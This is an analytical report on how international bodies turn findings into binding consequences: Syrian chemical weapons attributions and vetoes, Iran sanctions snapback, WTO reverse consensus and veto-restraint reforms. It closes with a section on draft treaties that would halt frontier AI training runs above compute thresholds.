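The JIM could name a perpetrator on evidence that met only its lowest standard, which resembles the commissions' "reasonable grounds to believe". The experts said that the JIM was not a court and could not determine criminal liability. According to the JIM's fourth report (United Nations, 2016), the investigators named nobody for three incidents in 2014, one at Kafr Zita and two at Al-Tamanah, because the evidence was too weak to meet even the lowest standard.

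The JIM attributed six attacks in all, according to a table by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. It held the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks at Talmenes in 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015, and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It held Islamic State responsible for sulfur mustard attacks at Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016.

In the Umm Hawsh case, investigators identified Islamic State as the attacker without visiting the scene. Two women had suffered mustard burns after a mortar shell hit a house. Experts worked out from the damage and from a second shell, stuck in a pavement, that the fire had come from the east or south-east. The shells had a range of one to two kilometres, and the Syrian army was more than eight kilometres away. Only Islamic State and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces were within range, and Islamic State held the ground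 to the east.

### The sanctions veto of February 2017

By the end of 2016 the JIM had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syria's government. Each violated resolution 2118, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States asked the Security Council to impose the measures it had promised. Their draft would have sanctioned 11 Syrians and 10 organisations and banned the supply of helicopters to the government.

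On 28 February 2017 nine members, the minimum required, voted for the draft. Russia, China and Bolivia voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia called the findings unconvincing and argued that sanctions would harm peace talks in Geneva. China considered it too early to act while investigations continued. Both had voted for resolution 2118 and for creating the JIM, but neither vote committed them to accepting its conclusions.

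Governments could still impose their own sanctions. The United States had sanctioned 18 Syrian officials in January, citing the JIM's findings, and the European Union sanctioned four senior officers in March. These sanctions can freeze property and block travel in the countries that adopt them, but they do not bind Russia, Iran or anyone else supplying Syria.

### Khan Shaykhun and the argument over methods

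Five weeks after the veto, sarin killed around 100 people and affected about 200 more in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat airbase three days later, more than six months before the JIM reached its conclusion.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) considered eight explanations for the release of sarin in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, including a bomb on the ground and an attack staged to incriminate the government. It found that the sarin came from a crater, most likely made by an aerial bomb. Videos authenticated by experts showed explosions across the town between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning, and a Syrian military aircraft was close by at about that time. A laboratory study found that the sarin had most likely been made with a chemical from Syria's original stockpile. Based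 on the combined evidence, the Mechanism was "confident" that Syria was responsible.

Syria's account was inconsistent. The government had said publicly that its air force bombed Khan Shaykhun with conventional weapons at around 11:30 or later, but an air force representative told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day. The flight records Syria supplied contained no reference to the town.

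The United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria* summarises the Security Council debate of 7 November 2017, in which the JIM's head, Edmond Mulet, defended the report. Russia's representative, Vladimir Safronkov, objected that the investigators had worked remotely, relied on rescue workers aligned with the opposition, and not followed a proper chain of custody. Mulet replied that Khan Shaykhun had been too dangerous to visit. The Nusrah Front, a group on the UN's terrorist list, controlled the town, and someone had filled the crater with concrete. A visit might also have exposed people who had helped the investigators.

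The custody objection had some merit, because OPCW staff had not collected the samples themselves. But Syria's government had separately given the OPCW samples from the site, and these also contained sarin. This makes it hard to believe the opposition contaminated the evidence, although it does not show who released the gas.

Russia also complained that the investigators had visited the Shayrat airbase in October without testing for sarin. Mulet said the base covered about ten square kilometres and they had little chance of finding any trace without knowing where to look. His explanation shows why a negative test would not have proved innocence, but it is a weaker reason for taking no samples, since a positive result would have been valuable.

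Safronkov rejected phrases such as "most likely", and Syria's representative had counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely" in the report. Russia was asking for the certainty that Lavrov had demanded in 2013, but the Council had never required it. The Council had asked the JIM to identify those responsible as far as was feasible, and the JIM could not have done so in a war zone if it had to eliminate every doubt.

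Russia's argument that another country could have copied Syria's sarin was harder to rule out. The investigators cautioned that the laboratory result concerned the origin of the ingredient, not who had used the sarin. The result helped their case mainly because it fitted the evidence of an aircraft and an aerial bomb, including a crater that a copied or stolen supply would not explain.

The JIM had not established which aircraft dropped the bomb or whether that aircraft came from Shayrat. Hospital records also listed dozens of patients as arriving before the attack. The investigators acknowledged such irregularities but did not think they undermined the main findings. Kazakhstan questioned the evidence on the aircraft and the hospital times, and Ethiopia wondered how the JIM could be so confident. These were fair questions, and Mulet probably overstated his case when he called the evidence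 "unmistakable", since the written report relied on the lowest of the JIM's three levels of evidence. Both countries still wanted the investigation to continue.

### Three vetoes in four weeks

The JIM's mandate was due to expire in mid-November. Russia had vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, saying it wanted to see the report first. On 16 November it vetoed a second American draft. The Council also rejected a Russian-backed text, which would have kept the JIM but required it to revisit its conclusions on Khan Shaykhun, with only four members in favour. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days to allow more time for negotiations.

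Russia was open to extending the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), but not if the existing findings stood. Its complaints about the JIM's methods were at best a reason to improve it. The investigators could name those responsible but could not impose sanctions, and the vetoes stopped them from naming anyone else.

In April 2018, after dozens of people died in a chemical attack at Douma, near Damascus, the United States proposed a new UN team to identify those responsible. Russia vetoed the proposal too. A few days later, the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian targets without the Council's authorisation.

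| Date | Body and proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Security Council: create the JIM | 15–0–0 | Adopted |
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council: sanctions on Syria | 9–3–3 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council: extend the JIM | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council: extend the JIM | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
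| 17 November 2017 | Security Council: extend the JIM for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 10 April 2018 | Security Council: create a new UN team | 12–2–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference: have OPCW staff identify attackers | 82–24, abstentions not counted | Adopted |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council: set Syria a 90-day deadline | 29–3–9 | Adopted |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference: suspend Syria's voting rights | 87–15–34 | Adopted |

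### Why the OPCW's members could act

The OPCW works closely with the UN but is a separate organisation with its own voting rules. Each member has one vote in its Conference. If members cannot reach consensus on a substantive decision, it needs two-thirds of those present and voting, not counting abstentions. The Executive Council has 41 elected members and needs two-thirds of all of them, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Neither body has permanent members with a veto.

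The United Kingdom proposed that the OPCW take over attribution. It had its own reasons, because it had accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. In June a special session of the Conference adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, eleven more than it needed.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that giving the OPCW this power would require amending the Convention. The Convention does not expressly give OPCW staff a general power to name perpetrators. But it lets the Conference take measures to ensure compliance, and its rules on investigating alleged attacks require inspectors to report information that might help identify a weapon's origin. The Conference used similar language in its 2018 decision, which asked staff to identify perpetrators by reporting information about "the origin of those chemical weapons".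 The decision reflects a reasonable reading of the Convention, although identifying where a weapon came from does not always identify who used it.

No court has settled the question. Later in 2018, Russia and China tried and failed to get the other members to order a review of the decision. In June 2026, China was still complaining that some OPCW accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

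### From a finding to a suspension

The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) investigated cases that the JIM had not reported on. Using "reasonable grounds to believe" as its standard of proof, it concluded in April 2020 that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in a week in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The chlorine attack hit a hospital.

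In later reports, the team blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma that April. In 2024 it attributed a 2015 mustard attack at Marea to Islamic State. Syria's government never let the team into the country.

Under Article XII of the Convention, the Conference can suspend a member's rights if it fails to correct a compliance problem after the Executive Council asks it to. The Council therefore responded to the Ltamenah finding first with a request. In July 2020 it gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The request passed by 29 votes to three, one more than the minimum of 28. Syria did none of what the Council asked, as the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records.

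The Conference suspended Syria's rights on 21 April 2021. The Oman Observer reported that 87 states voted in favour and 15 against, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria, while 34 abstained.

This procedure also made the standard of proof less important. By 2021 members could rely on the fact that Syria had missed a deadline, which was much easier to verify, and did not have to establish beyond doubt that a particular pilot had dropped sarin on Ltamenah.

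### How much the suspension achieved

The suspension was the first in the OPCW's history, according to Newsday. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but it remained a member, could still attend meetings and submit documents, and had to meet all its obligations. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* called the measure "largely symbolic".

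The Convention offered somewhat stronger options. In November 2023 the Conference recommended that members stop transfers to Syria of certain chemicals and equipment that could help it make weapons, but states that wanted to supply Syria could ignore the recommendation. The Conference could also bring the matter to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The Conference itself could not freeze Syrian assets worldwide or impose an arms embargo on every state.

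Assad's government did not change course after treaty members suspended its voting rights. When the government fell, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised about its chemical weapons declaration remained unresolved. The suspension can hardly explain why the attacks stopped, because the latest attack the IIT attributed to the government, at Douma, took place before the team existed. The Western air strikes and the army's recapture of most opposition areas are more plausible causes.

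The main achievement of the OPCW's members was to keep the investigations going. The JIM had closed with many incidents unexamined, and the IIT established responsibility for several of them. The OPCW also had to preserve its information and give it to the IIIM, so prosecutors could use it even if the Security Council would not. But the members had the votes for this in 2018 because most governments were willing to oppose Russia openly. A two-thirds majority is hard to reach, and a state with enough allies could block a decision without a formal veto.

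### Inspections since the fall of Assad

The new Syrian authorities promised to cooperate with the OPCW and recognised all its mandates, including the IIT's. Inspectors began returning in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former chemical weapons experts and received thousands of pages of documents. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved.

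Syria opened a military investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. In March 2026 the inspectors left Syria because of security threats in the region, and field visits stopped until the spring.

In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The discovery confirmed inspectors' long-held suspicion that Syria's declaration was incomplete. It also strengthens the case that the government carried out the 2013 Ghouta attack, although it does not prove this by itself. Syria added the newly found weapons and sites to its declaration in June.

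On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it. Syria had not done everything the Executive Council demanded in 2020, which was the condition set in 2021 for restoring its rights. The Conference had therefore voted in November 2025 to let the Executive Council restore them without that condition being met, after "taking into account any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Conference added that this would not create a precedent.

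In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, stresses that the 19 outstanding issues must be resolved. The members' decision was sensible, because continuing to punish a cooperative government for its predecessor's conduct could have discouraged it from opening more sites. But the decision also showed that members can relax a condition when they no longer want to enforce it. The next government to face suspension may ask for the same treatment, despite what the Conference said about precedent.

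Syria began destroying the weapons in September. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Some munitions may be too dangerous to move, so treaty members have allowed faster destruction on site in exceptional cases. Inspectors and Syrian officials must still preserve evidence of past attacks. If a team destroys a bomb before recording its markings and taking samples, prosecutors may be unable to link it to the unit that used others like it.

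## Procedures that make a finding binding without a new Security Council vote

In 2013 the Security Council promised measures against Syria if it failed to give up its chemical weapons, but imposing them required another resolution, which Russia and China vetoed in 2017. When the Council endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it decided instead that the old sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule, under which a trade ruling becomes binding unless every member rejects it. Under both rules, one powerful state cannot stop the consequence just by voting against it, but Russia, China and the United States have found other ways to weaken the result.

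### How Iran's case reached the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its board has 35 member governments, none with a veto. On 24 September 2005 the board voted 22 to one, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in "non compliance" with its inspection agreement, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005).

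The IAEA's statute requires the board to notify the Security Council of such a finding, but the board did not say when it would do so. Kerr explains in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that Western governments spent the next few months trying to win over Russia and China, which had both abstained. They agreed that the Council would not act until after the board's March meeting. On 4 February 2006 the board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

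The report did not compel Iran to do anything. Iran responded by ending its voluntary cooperation, and inspectors had to remove the cameras and seals that Iran's basic agreement did not require. On 11 February Iran began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for use in reactors or, at higher levels, in bombs.

The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran did not, and on 23 December the Council adopted resolution 1737, which banned trade with Iran related to its nuclear and missile programmes and froze the assets of people and companies involved in them. Resolutions in 2007, 2008 and 2010 added to the sanctions, and the last of these, resolution 1929, also created a panel of experts to report on violations. Russia and China voted for all of these resolutions, so the original sanctions passed by ordinary Council votes.

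### The snapback clause

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. But if Iran broke the agreement after the Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them.

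The Council dealt with this problem in resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the following steps:

1. A state that is party to the agreement notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
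2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it does not adopt the draft, the earlier sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The draft in the second step needs nine votes and no veto to pass, like any other substantive resolution. Defeating an ordinary sanctions draft blocks sanctions, but this draft would keep existing sanctions lifted, so defeating it restores them.

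| Result of the vote | Ordinary draft to impose sanctions | Snapback draft to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more in favour, no veto | Sanctions begin | Relief continues |
| Nine or more in favour, at least one veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

If fourteen members want to continue the relief and only the United Kingdom disagrees, the British veto brings the sanctions back. If only Russia wants to continue the relief, its veto cannot help, because the sanctions return when the draft resolution to continue the relief fails. Russia could propose a new resolution to lift them again, but that would need nine votes and the consent of the other four permanent members.

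Under this rule, the 2017 vote on Syria would have ended differently. Three of the nine members that wanted sanctions were permanent members, and any of them could have vetoed a draft to leave Syria unpunished. But Russia is very unlikely to have agreed to such a rule for Syria in 2013. Accepting it for Iran was easier, because Russia and China had already voted for the sanctions that might return, and without the rule those sanctions would probably have stayed in place.

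The clause had other limits that made it more acceptable. It was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed in the meantime if those contracts complied with the agreement and the Council's resolutions. The Council also stated that the agreement should not set a precedent for any other state.

Resolution 2231 contains a second default of the same kind. A joint commission of the agreement's parties reviewed proposals to supply Iran with certain nuclear goods, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting them within five working days.

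Snapback did not require a finding by an independent body. The IAEA's head had to report to the Council if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that an issue directly affected Iran's commitments, the same phrase that commissions of inquiry use. But his report could not start the 30-day period, which a government could start without it. The Council only promised to take account of the views of the states involved and of any opinion from an advisory board. This made the procedure hard to obstruct, but it let one government's belief take the place of an inspector's conclusion.

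The procedure could also be used only once. If the sanctions returned, most of the arrangements for relief would end, and Iran had warned that it would then stop honouring the agreement. A government that wanted to punish a small violation therefore had to risk losing the whole agreement.

### The votes of September 2025

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in 2019. In August 2020 the US tried to trigger snapback, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this. The Council's president did not put a draft to a vote, and the UN did not restore the sanctions committee.

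France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the agreement. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause expired, they notified the Council of Iran's non-performance. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025).

On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Council to continue sanctions relief for Iran, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not need their vetoes. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 for six months to allow more diplomacy, and lost by the same margin. The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

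Russia's representative told the Council there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback, and called the three European states "chronic violators" of the agreement. China blamed the American withdrawal, saying it had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits and left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Iran's representative insisted that the deadlines in resolution 2231 were binding and that the country's programme was peaceful.

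The United Kingdom replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant. This is the better reading of the text, which refers to what the notifying state "believes" and contains no condition about that state's own record. The Council also only "encourages" the participants to try the agreement's own dispute procedures.

Russia had a serious legal principle on its side. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ said that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. In 2023 the three European states had kept some missile-related sanctions that the agreement required them to lift, but they had remained parties and argued that Iran had broken its commitments first. The American attempt in 2020 was much weaker because the US had announced that it was leaving the agreement.

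No court has decided the dispute. China and Russia maintain that snapback never took place and that resolution 2231 therefore expired on 18 October 2025, removing the Iranian nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. The opposing view is that the notification was valid and that resolution 2231, by its own terms, did not expire because the old sanctions applied again. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out both positions and describes how the disagreement has spread to the rest of the Council's work.

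### How far states apply the restored sanctions

The UN restored the sanctions list and the website of the sanctions committee, which has the same members as the Council. The European Union and Japan reimposed their own matching measures within days. China and Russia do not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

Some other governments seem to treat the sanctions as legally binding. Between late September 2025 and early March 2026, the committee received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The committee held no meetings in that period, but it considered the requests and raised no objection. China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee.

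The committee decides by consensus, so China and Russia can block most of its work. They have kept it without a chair and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. They also rejected the UN's candidates for the panel of experts. The panel legally returned with the other measures but never had any members.

They could not use the veto to stop the Council from discussing the matter, because the agenda is a procedural question. In March 2026 Russia demanded a vote on whether to hold a briefing about the committee and lost 11 to two, with two abstentions. It lost a second vote in June by the same count. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that Liberia proposed at the June meeting that the UN Secretariat fill the gap with temporary reports.

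On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The next day, Russia and China opposed reviving the Council's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The finding therefore reached a Council that could not supervise the sanctions most of its members said were already in force.

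The panel of experts had a one-year mandate that ran out on 26 September. The United States proposed an extension on 17 September. Eleven members supported it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The committee survived because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*).

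The United Kingdom told the General Assembly that the sanctions remained binding on every member state, but that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). By October the US wanted a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud (2026), *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Such a body could publish violations, but governments that reject the sanctions would have little reason to cooperate with it.

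Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether governments could recreate the panel. Snapback has failed that test, but the test is somewhat too strict, since the sanctions still give willing governments a legal basis for freezing assets and stopping shipments. Without a panel, however, the Council has no independent account of how many governments do so.

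Snapback has not restored inspections either. According to the United Kingdom, Iran has accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons, and the IAEA cannot verify where it is. Because Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026, it is impossible to say how much the sanctions alone contributed to this outcome.

### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

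A government that believes another WTO member has broken trade rules can bring a case before a panel, usually of three experts. The panel's report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member, adopts it. Under WTO rules, consensus means that no member present formally objects.

Before 1995, under the earlier trade agreement, GATT, governments could adopt a report on a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. Under the WTO, members adopt a report unless there is a consensus against it, a rule trade lawyers call "reverse" or "negative" consensus. Blocking a ruling now requires the agreement of the government that won.

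The same rule applies to the creation of a panel, which a government can delay at one meeting but cannot prevent at the next. It also applies when the loser does not comply with a ruling. The winner can then get permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, unless every member opposes it.

The reversal did not extend to appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from losing governments. The body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Appointing them takes an ordinary consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment. The United States objected to new appointments and reappointments for more than two years, and in December 2019 the number of members fell below three, according to JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019).

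American officials complained that the judges had exceeded their authority and missed deadlines, and some other governments agreed with parts of this criticism. But the consensus rule let one member close the appeal court without persuading any other member to change it. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the Trump administration's policy.

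Closing the Appellate Body also undermined reverse consensus, because members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can now file an appeal that never ends, because the court has no judges. This gives it almost the same power to block a ruling that it had before 1995.

The United States has itself appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act to the WTO Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. On 24 February 2026, it blocked a proposal from 130 members to start filling the vacancies, for the 95th time. It blocked the proposal for the 100th time that September, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

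The old default still applies to trade disputes if the loser does not appeal. The European Union won a case over American duties on Spanish olives, the US did not appeal, and WTO members later authorised the EU to retaliate. Some members have also agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead.

Two governments can also agree to postpone the decision. The USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a case in which the parties wanted more time for talks. Members would still consider the panel's report later under reverse consensus, unless one side appealed first. Governments also continue to bring new cases. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties.

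These workarounds depend on the losing government's restraint or its earlier consent to arbitration. The European Union told other WTO members in July 2026 that the organization had not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute resolution since 11 December 2019 (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)).

In both the Iranian and WTO cases, the drafters prevented a single state from blocking the legal consequence, but they still required consensus to appoint the people needed to apply it or to finish the process. They could have let existing judges or experts stay until successors took over, or let the UN Secretary-General or the WTO's director-general fill a vacancy after a deadline. The WTO's drafters could also have made a panel's report final if no appeal court was available. Such rules would remove an easy way to block the process, though they could not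 make a hostile government enforce sanctions or obey a ruling.

### Debates after a veto

Other reforms leave the Security Council's voting rules alone and try to discourage vetoes. On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, an initiative led by Liechtenstein, which had also proposed the investigative mechanism for Syria. The Assembly's president must now convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The United Nations' *General Assembly Debate on Security Council Veto of Resolution on Gaza Ceasefire* describes this as a standing mandate, so the debate doesn't require a vote.

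The resolution invites the Council to send the Assembly a report on the veto and lets the state that cast it speak early in the debate. That state does not have to attend or justify the veto. By April 2026 the Assembly had held its 21st meeting under this procedure (United Nations, 2026). It held another debate after the vetoes on the Iran panel.

A General Assembly debate cannot revive a vetoed draft resolution, but it can help supporters find votes for an Assembly resolution, such as one recommending sanctions or creating an investigative mechanism. The political damage to a state that casts a veto is hard to measure, and Russia, China and the United States have all continued to use the veto since 2022.

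### Pledges not to block action on mass atrocities

In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The same year, a group of smaller states called Accountability, Coherence and Transparency drew up a code of conduct for all current and future Council members. Governments that sign it promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The promise also covers elected members, whose support a sponsor needs to get the nine votes required to pass a resolution.

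More than 120 states have signed the code. Among the permanent members, France and the United Kingdom have signed, but China, Russia and the United States have not. France and the United Kingdom last cast a veto in 1989, so they gave up little by signing.

The word "credible" also lets each government judge for itself whether a draft qualifies. In 2014 Russia argued that referring Syria to the ICC would prolong the war. Had it signed such a code, it could still have vetoed the draft by claiming that it was not a credible way to end atrocities. A finding by a commission of inquiry can make this excuse less convincing, but the code does not oblige anyone to accept the finding, and no court can enforce the promise.

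### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI and decisions on settlement through regional organisations, but not on decisions under Chapter VII.

Even within Chapter VI, the Council has to agree that there is a "dispute" and that a particular member is a party to it, which it has rarely tried to do. Members can avoid the rule by calling a conflict a "situation", and they have little incentive to insist on a duty that might later apply to them.

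After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the sponsors of a draft Security Council resolution condemning the invasion removed a reference to Chapter VII before the vote. Russia voted against the draft. Norway said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained, but the Council treated its vote as a veto.

Observing the duty to abstain would help pass some resolutions that call for negotiations or recommend a settlement. It would not have saved the Syrian referral, because the duty does not cover Chapter VII resolutions and Russia and China were not parties to the war in 2014. Extending the duty to Chapter VII would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

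### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who makes the finding | What happens by default | Who can stop it | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA report to the Security Council | The IAEA's board | The Council may discuss it; no sanctions follow | Any permanent member can veto sanctions | The first sanctions came 15 months after the 2005 finding; in 2026 the sanctions committee was blocked |
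| Snapback on Iran | A party to the nuclear agreement, on its own belief | Earlier sanctions return after 30 days | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoes continued relief | Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned and ended the expert panel |
| WTO reverse consensus | A dispute panel | Members adopt the ruling | All members together or, since 2019, a loser that appeals | The US blocked appointments, so appeals cannot finish |
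| Debate under resolution 76/262 | Nobody; a veto is enough | The Assembly meets within ten working days | No single state; an emergency session can replace the debate | The vetoed draft stays defeated |
| Pledges of veto restraint | Each government judges for itself | Signatories do not vote against a credible draft | Any permanent member willing to use its veto | China, Russia and the US have not signed |
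| Duty to abstain | The Council decides whether there is a dispute and who is a party | A party must abstain under Chapter VI | Members that decline to apply the rule | Russia vetoed a draft on its own invasion in 2022 |

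## Whether a finding could halt AI training

Some researchers want governments to agree in advance to stop training the most capable AI systems if a particular sign of danger appears. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips. Under such an agreement, a trigger finding would be a formal conclusion that the sign has appeared, for example that a model can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. This finding would lead to a binding halt, meaning a legal duty to stop training.

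No such agreement exists, but researchers have published drafts. In June 2026, the US government showed that, without a treaty, it could make a company withdraw AI models already on the market.

### What the drafts would require

Most drafts set limits on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early example and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews later proposals. Some of these have several tiers, so that only a joint international laboratory could train models above one limit and nobody could train them above a higher one.

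One of these proposals would ban training that uses more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Another would ban training above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety methods exist. Inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the chips used and how long they ran. But the level of risk is a matter of judgement, and the government whose company has to stop would probably dispute it.

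The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, has published a full draft treaty with a commentary. Its researchers want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

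The ban would already apply to large training runs, so nobody would have to show that a particular one was dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft still needs findings for smaller training runs and suspected cheating. It creates a technical body to monitor training and an Executive Council to supervise it. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China.

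| Decision | Who takes it | Evidence required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The training code and data, using only approved techniques | Both must approve in writing |
| Pause a run that is under way | The technical body | Signs of "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | None, but the US or China can veto the order |
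| Inspect a suspected site | The Executive Council | Credible information | Consensus |
| Declare a violation | The Executive Council | No standard specified | Consensus |
| Take "protective action" | Any member state | Credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence | None; the Council reviews the action |

These rules make it easier to prevent a training run than to stop one. China could block an American run by withholding its approval, but once the run had started, the United States could veto the technical body's order to pause it. The draft also does not require an accused member of the Council to abstain, so either country could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this position because no agreement would work without them.

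The deadlines are much shorter than those in earlier treaties. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council agreed on an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions, recommend protective action or order the state to give up AI hardware.

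Under the draft, protective action can mean hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other members promise not to retaliate. This gives the draft some force when the Council is deadlocked, but it lets each government judge the evidence for itself, as the United States did when it attacked a Syrian airbase in 2017.

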